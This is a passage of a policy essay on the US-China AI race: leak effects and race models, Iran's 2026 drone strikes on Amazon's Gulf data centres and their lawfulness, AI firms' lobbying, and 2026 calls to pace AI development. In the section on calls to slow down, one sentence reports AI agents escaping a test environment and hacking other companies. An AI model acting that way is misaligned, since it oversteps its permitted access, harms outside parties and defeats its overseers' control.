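Manus was legally based in Singapore, but Beijing had more power over the company than Singapore did because it could stop the founders from travelling. Other Chinese founders who want foreign buyers may decide to leave China earlier, or to take their families and engineers with them.

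### Do leaks discourage a race or make it more reckless?

A leak shortens the leader's advantage. Suppose a military AI system costs 60 units to develop and gives its owner an advantage worth 10 units a month until the rival has something similar. With a twelve-month lead, the advantage is worth 120, so the state gains 60 by racing to build the system. If a leak cuts the lead to four months, the advantage is worth only 40 and the state loses 20. Racing is worthwhile here only if the lead lasts more than six months, so leaks should discourage states from racing.

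But the race is also closer, which may make those who stay in it less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models this effect with several teams competing to be the first to build a very powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1, and more precaution slows it down. The winner's level of precaution is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

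If the teams know one another's abilities, the leader's level of precaution is Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead and *e* is the enmity between the teams. If the leader took more precautions, the team behind could gain by cutting its own and overtaking. Enmity is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins, and 1 if a rival's safe victory would be as bad for it as a disaster.

If full precautions take twelve months, a four-month lead makes Δ one third, and the chance of a disaster then depends heavily on enmity.

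| Leader's advantage | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 months | 67% | 33% | 0% |

The same leak can therefore lead one government to give up racing and another to race more recklessly. Which effect is stronger depends largely on three assumptions.

Leaks discourage racing only if the advantage ends when the rival catches up. If a four-month lead were enough to win a war or secure permanent dominance, it would be worth as much as a twelve-month lead. The American officials Farrell described believed something close to this, so leaks gave them little reason to spend less.

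Leaks reduce caution only if enmity between the governments is high. Governments that feared an AI disaster much more than a rival's success could keep all their precautions even with a short lead.

The follower must also be able to overtake the leader. In the model, it can do so by dropping its precautions, but a company that learns mainly by copying can't get far ahead of the AI system it copies. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. American developers have room to be more cautious than the narrow gap suggests if distillation is the main reason for China's progress, as the US government claims. They have more reason to hurry if the progress comes mostly from Chinese engineering, because China could then take the lead.

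There is little sign so far that leaks discourage investment. When DeepSeek's R1 showed in January 2025 how quickly a Chinese company could match OpenAI's methods, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Investors evidently feared that expensive computing power would earn less. But Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta increased their spending that year to a combined total of well over $300 billion. Washington has also responded to distillation by trying to protect the American lead rather than treating the race as less worth winning.

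It is harder to tell whether leaks have made developers less careful. Google cited competition when it dropped its weapons pledge, but no public evidence links that decision to a particular leak.

### When rivals can't separate commerce from military work

Leaks also affect how governments interpret ordinary business. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) argues that a state feels less secure when it can't tell whether a rival's technology is for civilian or military use. Kot traces this doubt to AI's dual-use nature, the rival government's power to direct private companies, and the ties between the rival's civilian and military industries. When that power and those ties are both strong, a foreign government may treat any sale to a civilian company as a possible sale to the military.

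Kot uses this to explain American export policy. From the 1990s, Washington generally approved exports of dual-use technology to China for civilian use and refused those that would directly help its military. Separating the two became harder as Xi Jinping pushed civilian companies to work with the military, under a policy China calls military-civil fusion. The chip controls of October 2022 therefore covered the whole country, including companies with no interest in weapons.

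The evidence fits Kot's argument, but Kot studied only one pair of countries and acknowledges that this limits the conclusion. The United States might have restricted a stronger China even if Chinese companies had been plainly civilian, so military-civil fusion may have been only the justification. China became richer, more technically advanced and more assertive over the same years, which makes it hard to separate the effect of fusion from the effect of China's rise.

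A Chinese official could apply the same reasoning to the United States. Google, OpenAI and xAI have agreed to classified work for the Pentagon. Meta opened Llama to American and allied forces, and its executives called Meta a proud American company. Beijing cited only laws and regulations for its order on Manus, so outsiders cannot tell whether Meta's military work influenced it. But each new defence contract makes it harder for an American AI company to persuade China that an acquisition there is purely commercial.

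## Iran's strikes on American data centres in the Gulf

A government that can't separate a foreign company's commercial business from its military work may stop trading with the company, and in wartime may attack its property. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

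### Why American companies built in the Gulf

AI uses a lot of electricity, and slow permits and crowded power grids make it hard to add data centres in the United States. Industrial customers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia pay five or six cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly half the American rate, according to Latitude Media. Gulf governments also own investment funds that can finance large projects quickly. The Gulf is also closer to users in South Asia. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, puts the round trip for a request from South Asia at 25 to 40 milliseconds to the Gulf, compared with 150 to 200 to the American east coast.

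Washington wanted the Gulf states to build their AI on American rather than Chinese technology. In 2024 Microsoft bought a $1.5 billion stake in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and the deal pushed G42 to give up its ties with Huawei. War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) compares American-backed data centres to military bases, because Washington can use access to chips and cloud services as leverage over the host country.

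The largest project is a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the American and Emirati presidents unveiled in May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42 leads the project. The first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, will cost $30 billion, and its American partners include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States in return for Nvidia's chips, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The companies were therefore already serving American policy towards China before the war with Iran began.

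The Gulf states hoped to get protection as well as technology, by becoming important enough to Google, Microsoft and OpenAI that Washington would have another reason to defend them. Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations called AI "the mother of all insurance policies", but Semafor noted shortly before the war that the idea was untested. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* warned at about the same time that Iran and its allies, which had attacked oil facilities in earlier conflicts, could attack data centres too.

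### The attacks

The drones struck the two Emirati sites directly, and another drone landed near an Amazon site in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon reported structural damage, power cuts and water damage from fighting the fires. Cloud companies divide each region into "availability zones", groups of data centres separate enough that one group can keep working if another fails. The strikes took two of the three Emirati zones offline at once, so a customer with a backup in a second zone could still lose service. Banking, payment and delivery apps failed across the Gulf.

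On 11 March an Iranian news agency linked to the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, published a list of 29 "tech targets" in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE. The targets belonged to Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Google, Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir. The same day, a strike in Tehran hit a data centre linked to Bank Sepah and disrupted Iranian soldiers' pay, according to CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*.

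On 31 March the Guard named 18 companies and said it would start attacking their facilities in the Middle East the next day. The list included Apple, Meta, Tesla and HP as well as the large cloud companies. G42 appeared to be the only non-American company on it, according to Capacity's *Iran’s IRGC lists US tech firms as ‘potential targets’* (2026), though Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) counts two. In April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the Stargate UAE site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked.

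The United States and Iran signed a 60-day ceasefire on 17 June, but it held for little more than a week, according to Al Bawaba's *US-Iran ceasefire expires today* (2026). On 21 July Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Amazon declined to comment. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) reports that satellite images showed extensive damage, and counts at least five data centres that Iran or the United States had attacked by early August.

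### Did the sites do military work?

Iran has given different reasons for the strikes. According to Kahn's *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026), the Fars news agency said Iran attacked the Bahrain site in March "to identify the role of these centers" in enemy military and intelligence work. The Guard accused the 18 companies of helping to plan and monitor targets for American strikes. In July it said Amazon provided cloud services to US military intelligence. But it also called the July attack retaliation for American strikes on an unfinished nuclear power plant at Darkhovin, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026).

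Amazon works for the US military. It has a share of the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud contract and hosts Palantir's Maven targeting system. American forces reportedly used Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud, to assess intelligence and identify targets in Iran.

However, Amazon's cloud covers much of the world, and nobody has shown publicly that any of this work took place in the UAE or Bahrain. The Pentagon requires its cloud suppliers to keep its data in the United States, unless the data are on its own premises or an official authorises an exception, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. Military use of the Gulf sites is still possible, because running AI close to the fighting reduces the time data take to travel. Responsible Statecraft goes beyond the evidence when it says the cloud serving Gulf banks also processed targeting data for the war.

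Two researchers at RUSI, a British defence think tank, argue in *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* that Iran deliberately targeted the Emirati data centres but is very unlikely to have known whether they hosted military work.

### When is a data centre a lawful target?

Iran, Israel and the United States are not parties to the 1977 treaty that sets out the rules on choosing targets, but the main rules bind them as customary law. Just Security applies those rules to the strikes.

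An attacker may lawfully target only military objectives. To count as one, a building must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must bring a definite military advantage. A data centre's status depends mainly on what it does now or will do. One that runs a targeting system qualifies, but one that only stores personnel records for park rangers employed by the army does not. A company's contract with the Pentagon is not enough, because the particular building has to be doing the military work.

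An attacker must determine whether a data centre is a military target before striking it and, under the prevailing view, must treat it as civilian if in doubt. Bombing a data centre to find out what is in it, as Fars described Iran doing, is therefore unlawful.

If a building serves both military and civilian customers, the whole building becomes a military objective. Attacking it is still unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States and Israel don't count damage to civilian servers inside the building as part of that harm, but the International Committee of the Red Cross does. An attacker must also consider foreseeable physical harm elsewhere, for example to patients whose hospital loses a critical service. A banking app that stops working doesn't count unless it leads to something like severe hunger.

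The advantage may be small if the army keeps copies of its data at other sites. The attacker must also take feasible precautions, such as disabling the military servers with a cyberattack instead of a bomb.

Just Security reaches no final verdict on whether the strikes were lawful, because too little is public about what the sites did. The strikes were unlawful if the sites did no military work and were not about to. On the public evidence, the strikes were probably unlawful, since Iran's own account suggests that it was guessing about the sites' use.

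Armed forces that use commercial data centres also have a duty to do what is feasible to keep military work away from civilians. South Korea built a separate data centre for its military, and Amazon makes self-contained ones that the Pentagon can put wherever it chooses. If the Pentagon instead used a few servers in an Amazon data centre in Dubai, then under the American reading of the law an enemy could lawfully destroy an Emirati bank's servers in the same building without counting them as civilian damage.

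### Did foreign ownership protect the data centres?

Foreign investment in a data centre should discourage attacks on it, because the damage would hurt several countries and might bring the owner's home state into the war, but military contracts should make attacks more likely, because destroying the building becomes more useful. Iran's strikes fit the prediction about military contracts better, but they are a poor test of whether foreign investment discourages attacks.

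Suppose Iran values destroying a data centre at 5 and a war with the United States at −100. In peacetime, any risk of war above 5 per cent would deter the attack. By 1 March the United States was already bombing Iran, so Iran had much less to lose by attacking an American company. Amazon had run data centres in Bahrain since 2019, apparently without an Iranian air strike. That is consistent with deterrence, though Iran may have had no reason to attack them.

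Once the war had begun, the wider economic damage gave Iran a reason to attack the data centres. The RUSI researchers suggest that Iran wanted to spoil the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest, to hurt the technology companies that drive the American stock market, and to disrupt daily life. Iran's published threats concentrated on American companies, although Alibaba and other Chinese companies also operate in the region and striking any foreign company might have frightened investors. Iran therefore seems to have cared which country a company came from.

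The effect of military contracts is harder to separate from that of nationality. All four holders of the Pentagon's cloud contract were on the list of 29 sites. But the later list also named Apple and Tesla, which are not known mainly for military work, and Iran attacked refineries and tourist sites. Iran may have used the contracts more to justify the strikes than to choose its targets. A researcher at Georgia Tech similarly suggests that Iran may have been punishing the UAE for its ties with the United States.

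By building data centres in the Gulf, Amazon put American property within range of cheap drones that could not have reached Virginia. An American supplier that operated only at home would have had no buildings in the Gulf for Iran to hit. Iran might still have attacked a purely Emirati supplier, even without an American name on the building.

There is no public sign that the data centres made Washington hesitate, though the same exposure could in principle have restrained it. In the bargaining model, property that Iran can destroy adds to what the United States would lose in a war, and Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) points out that such sites can be held hostage. But the data centres were a small part of the companies' business. Microsoft had committed $15.2 billion to the UAE and Amazon $5.3 billion to Saudi Arabia, while Amazon plans capital spending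 of $220 billion in 2026. The insurance policy that Cook described did not keep the Gulf states out of the war either.

### Did the strikes widen the war?

Iran began firing at neighbouring countries on 28 February, a day before it hit Amazon's data centres, so the data centres did not bring the UAE or Bahrain into the war, though they did add a new kind of target. Egypt Independent describes an American attack on an Iranian data centre as a response, so the two sides may have begun to retaliate in kind.

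Data centres were a small part of Iran's campaign. According to Soliman, Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones by 6 May, and 403 of them got through. The three Amazon sites damaged in March can account for only a few of those. With so many drones available, Iran probably didn't have to spare a refinery or an air base to hit a data centre, so the March strikes look like an addition to its other attacks.

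The July strike more plausibly replaced a more harmful attack. If Iran wanted to retaliate for the attack on Darkhovin, it could instead have hit power stations in the Gulf, which could have harmed far more people. Striking a prominent American building with few people inside may have been less dangerous. This is a guess about Iranian planning, and the July strike still continued the fighting after a ceasefire had failed.

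Emily Harding of CSIS wants Washington to announce that it will treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the United States, and to answer the first one with decisive force. That might protect data centres in peacetime, but it would also give the United States a reason to go to war over an attack on one. It is hard to tell from the 2026 strikes whether the threat would work, because Iran was already under attack.

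### Insurance and investment after the strikes

The damage lasted longer than early accounts suggested. Winston Ma, who teaches at New York University, wrote in the spring that only three of the Gulf's 233 data centres had been damaged and that the system had "absorbed the strike". In September Amazon said it could not recover data held only in one of its three Emirati zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Most customers had moved to other regions by then. Amazon says it is replacing the equipment.

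Within weeks, insurers raised their prices and reduced the cover they would sell. An executive at the broker Aon said that the annual price of $100 million of cover against war and terrorism had risen from $250,000 before the war to $5 million (Hoffman, 2026, *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*). At those rates, insuring the entire $30 billion Stargate project would have cost $75 million a year before the war and $1.5 billion afterwards. No insurer would sell such a policy, since the most cover a developer could buy for one site had fallen from $3 billion to about $100 million.

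Even so, the largest investors have mostly stayed. A week after the first strikes, the Canadian company Brookfield confirmed a $20 billion AI partnership with Qatar's state fund. Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, is seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors and still plans more than 6 gigawatts of computing capacity, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). In November OpenAI signed new agreements in Abu Dhabi, and Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a share in a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round, according to Lee's *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (2026).

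Soliman concludes that Iran failed to frighten investors away, because the Gulf still has cheap energy, state money and a favourable location. This conclusion is largely right for the Gulf governments, which treat AI as a national project and can wait decades for a return. It is less certain for American companies, some of which were waiting to see how the war would end. Iran and the United States had still not settled the war in early December.

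The UAE has kept building but is changing its plans. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that G42 and its partners have finished the first two buildings of the Abu Dhabi campus, which provide 200 megawatts, or 4 per cent of the planned total. According to Reuters' sources in the Straits Times article, officials will probably spread most of the remainder across the country instead of building it on one site. Officials are also considering putting the most sensitive data, including the military's, inside mountains, which would help separate it from civilian work. The new designs include missile and drone interceptors and electronic jammers, so the UAE's investment in AI is now also adding to its military build-up.

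## What AI firms ask governments to do about rivals

OpenAI asked the US government to promote American AI abroad so that other countries would not build on Chinese AI. Two months later, the American and Emirati presidents unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus, the kind of project that such a policy would encourage. AI companies therefore affect military competition through their products and through their advice to governments about how dangerous a rival is and what to do about it.

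### OpenAI's requests in 2025

In March 2025 the Trump administration was collecting comments for a national AI plan. OpenAI wrote in its submission that America's lead was narrow and shrinking, and called DeepSeek state-subsidised and state-controlled. It cited competition with China in support of nearly everything it asked for:

- relief from state AI laws, since state legislatures were considering 781 bills on the subject;
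- a legal right to train models on copyrighted work, without which "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could use any data they liked;
- export rules that favoured countries willing to keep Chinese AI technology out;
- more government purchases of AI, and help with financing data centres and power supplies.

That October, OpenAI applied the same argument to electricity. China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51, so the company asked the US government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres.

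Most of these measures would have helped OpenAI even if China had no AI industry. Newspapers and authors were suing it over copyright, and few companies want to follow fifty sets of state rules. The requests are therefore weak evidence of how dangerous OpenAI thinks China is. The argument about China may still be right, and the gap in new power plants is real.

The Trump administration's AI plan, *Winning the Race*, included faster permits for data centres and a programme to promote AI exports. The race argument worked less well when others could see what they would lose. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. When OpenAI's finance chief suggested in November that the government might guarantee the company's borrowing, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI.

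### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its chip supply, build powerful AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking machines from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and share its benefits with countries that supported the coalition. Under this plan, even the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually do better by accepting the offer than by competing. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

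The plan depends on chip controls. In an essay that SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes, Amodei wrote that China was several years behind in mass-producing advanced chips, and that the critical period for AI would probably fall within those years. Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security policy, told senators that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important factor Washington could control.

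In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks the danger of a Chinese lead has been asserted more than shown. He asks how a slight advantage in models would become military domination, and how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming one.

By Copeland's reasoning, China might react badly, because a state that expects to become permanently inferior has a reason to act before that happens. Amodei's answer is that the coalition would offer to share the benefits, but China would have to trust a coalition strong enough to break its promise.

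### Palantir, Helsing and their investors

Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, wants Silicon Valley to build weapons. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), he and Nicholas Zamiska argue that engineers owe a debt to the country that made their industry possible, and that America's adversaries will develop AI weapons whatever American companies decide. Palantir told investors in 2020 that it does not work with the Chinese Communist Party.

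Helsing, a Munich company that makes military AI and attack drones, says it works only for democracies and is mainly concerned with Russia. One of its founders, Gundbert Scherf, said in 2025 that Europe could build a "drone wall" along NATO's eastern flank within a year. Helsing would profit from such a wall, but the threat was already clear because Russia had invaded Ukraine three years earlier. Helsing also wants Europe to rely on European technology, which would help the company compete with American suppliers such as Palantir.

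*How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego 2026) cites estimates that defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion of venture capital between January and October 2025, more than double the total for 2024. All private defence investment in 2025 exceeded $48 billion. This was less than 2 per cent of world military spending, but the investors will lose money unless governments keep buying new weapons for years.

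Bego also describes the rise of "patriotic tech", in which commercial AI companies present their work as supporting their government's aims. She expects this to increase distrust between countries and encourage them to stop depending on each other's technology. She calls her forecasts speculative, but this one fits Kot's argument that a state feels less secure when it can't separate a rival's companies from its armed forces.

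### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated slowdown or temporary pause in AI development, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). It warned that AI systems might soon improve themselves without human oversight. That month the press reported that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers at the National Security Agency to conduct offensive cyber operations. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* presumes that the targets were China and Iran. If so, Anthropic was helping to attack China while calling for a pause that needed China's cooperation.

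On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies. A week later AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026). Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

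Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
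3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk responded favourably to the call. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

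*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) called for legislation requiring risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. The legislation would also make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still rejected a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

### Is it regulatory capture?

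Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes public rules to serve itself. Limits on the speed of AI development tend to favor the leading company, and Karpf gives some grounds for suspicion, since Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

But other parts of the plan would not suit Anthropic. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei arguing that US states should be free to pass stricter laws and that obeying the new rules should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company that mainly wanted protection would ask for the opposite on both points, as OpenAI did on state laws in 2025. Sacks's charge is therefore more convincing about who would benefit from a slowdown than about why Amodei proposed it.

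### Would a slowdown include China?

If American companies alone slowed down, their lead would shrink. A single 90-day wait would halve a six-month lead if Chinese developers kept working at full speed. Chinese developers who depend on copying American models would also slow down, but others would not. Amodei therefore wants to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and he supports the three chip bills that Congress is attaching to the annual defence bill.

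Beijing objects to this combination. China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. This reading is fair, because Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice that lead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, also doubts that China would accept a deal that kept it permanently in second place. To encourage a mutual deal, Salib wants Washington to be ready to threaten to hold China back, which he calls "throttling".

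| Proposal | China's part | How anyone would check |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's coalition, 2024 | An adversary to outcompete, then win over | Not addressed |
| OpenAI's submission, 2025 | A rival to keep out of other markets | Export rules |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Possible, through an "international effort" | Tools that do not exist yet |
| Amodei's three steps, September 2026 | The third step | Evaluators inside companies, but no settled method between states |
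| White House accord, September 2026 | None | Companies' own controls and audits |

Embedded evaluators could check a Chinese company only if Beijing let them in. Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND suggested other methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), including whistleblower programmes, security features built into AI chips and separate monitoring devices attached to the chips. These methods need to cover most of a country's chips. Export controls make that harder because they push Chinese developers towards smuggled chips and Huawei's. But a country with fewer chips can also gain less by cheating.

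### Contacts between the two sides

American and Chinese AI experts have been talking about safety for several years. The *Financial Times* reported that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023, with the knowledge of the American, British and Chinese governments, but no public agreement followed. In March 2024 Western and Chinese scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and proposed non-binding "red lines" for AI, such as helping people build weapons of mass destruction or copying itself without human approval.

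American and Chinese companies have made one joint promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu AI (now Z.AI), agreed to publish plans for managing severe risks. Most of the American signatories had published theirs by early 2025, but Zhipu apparently had not. Two years after the summit, American agencies accused Zhipu of distilling American models, which means training its own models on their outputs.

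The two governments have since moved further than the companies. During Xi's state visit in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that the White House calls it a dialogue on "super intelligence" because Trump dislikes the term AI. The governments plan to exchange methods for testing models before release but have not committed to slowing development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Neither has said publicly who will staff the channel or what will happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

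On 20 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But compliance would be hard to check, because outsiders can't see whether an officer considered a computer's recommendation or just approved it.

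The companies may have helped to bring about the September agreement, which came two weeks after Amodei's essay and two months after the employees' letter. However, both governments spoke of the "next" exchange, which suggests that talks had already begun. The companies can claim more credit for putting the subject on the agenda than for the agreement itself, which leaves out the limits on speed that Amodei wanted.

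### Who gains from talk of a race?

A company can profit by telling officials that a rival country is catching up. Officials who believe this worry more about falling behind than about paying too much or regulating too little, so they sign contracts, offer subsidies or relax rules. The company receives much of the benefit, but the whole country bears the risk that the rival will arm in response. A company that sells to the rival has a reason not to raise alarm, because an alarmed government may ban those sales.

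Companies' positions mostly match this account.

| Company | Government business | Business in China | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir | 55 per cent of revenue in 2024 | None | More military AI |
| OpenAI | Pentagon contract of up to $200 million, against revenue of about $13 billion in 2025 | None officially | Lighter rules and help with infrastructure |
| Anthropic | At most $100 million a year from the Pentagon before its exclusion | None officially | Chip controls, then pacing |
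| Nvidia | Small | $2.4 billion of licensed chips in one quarter | Permission to sell |

Defence contracts can explain Palantir's position but not those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which have much more to gain from regulation, cheap power and weaker Chinese competitors than from defence work. The match between firms' sales and their positions on China is also weaker evidence of commercial motives than it looks, because a firm's beliefs can determine whom it sells to. Anthropic chose to give up its Chinese-controlled customers, so its fear of China can't simply result from having no business there. Even Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who lobbied for chip sales to China, told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that China would win the AI race. He was warning about commercial competition and used the warning to argue for lighter regulation and cheaper energy.

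Lobbying spending indicates how much AI companies care about policy, but not which of their arguments work. From 2023 to 2025, OpenAI's annual federal lobbying spending rose from $260,000 to about $3 million, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to about the same amount. Nvidia spent about $5 million in 2025. Election spending is far larger. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised $125 million in 2025 to oppose strict AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. Companies on both sides use fear of China to argue for opposite policies. Leading the Future argues that a patchwork of state laws would help China, while Anthropic's side argues that selling it chips would.

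There are few systematic studies of what AI firms ask governments to do about rivals. *Mainframes* (2020), a CSET study, examined more than 4,000 English-language articles about AI. Over seven years, the number that described AI as a competition grew, but their share of all articles about AI fell. These articles don't show what companies told officials in private. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei and colleagues, comes closer to studying lobbying. It draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts, 15 of whom named agenda-setting as a way companies influence policy. But these are experts' impressions, and the study was not specifically about China.

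### Do companies create the sense of threat?

American officials worried about China's military technology before today's AI companies said much about it. In 2014 the Pentagon began a programme to offset Chinese and Russian advances, partly with autonomous systems. China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. Washington imposed its first broad chip controls in early October 2022, almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

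Companies have still influenced official thinking. In 2018 Congress created a commission on AI and national security, led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Its members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and in 2021 it concluded that America was unprepared to compete. People also move between government and AI companies. Chhabra worked on technology policy in Biden's National Security Council, then joined Anthropic and told the Senate that Biden had acted too slowly. Because officials and companies share staff and arguments, it is hard to trace exactly where an idea began.

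The companies seem to have reinforced a fear that the US government already had, much as Mulliner did with the Admiralty in 1909. They seem to have influenced the government's response more than the fear itself. They may do more to create a sense of threat in China, where the commerce ministry treated a chief executive's essay as evidence of American policy. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote in September that he felt forced to join a "cruel arms race" even though AI would soon do his job as well as he could. One of his reasons for continuing, according to *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), was that he did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.
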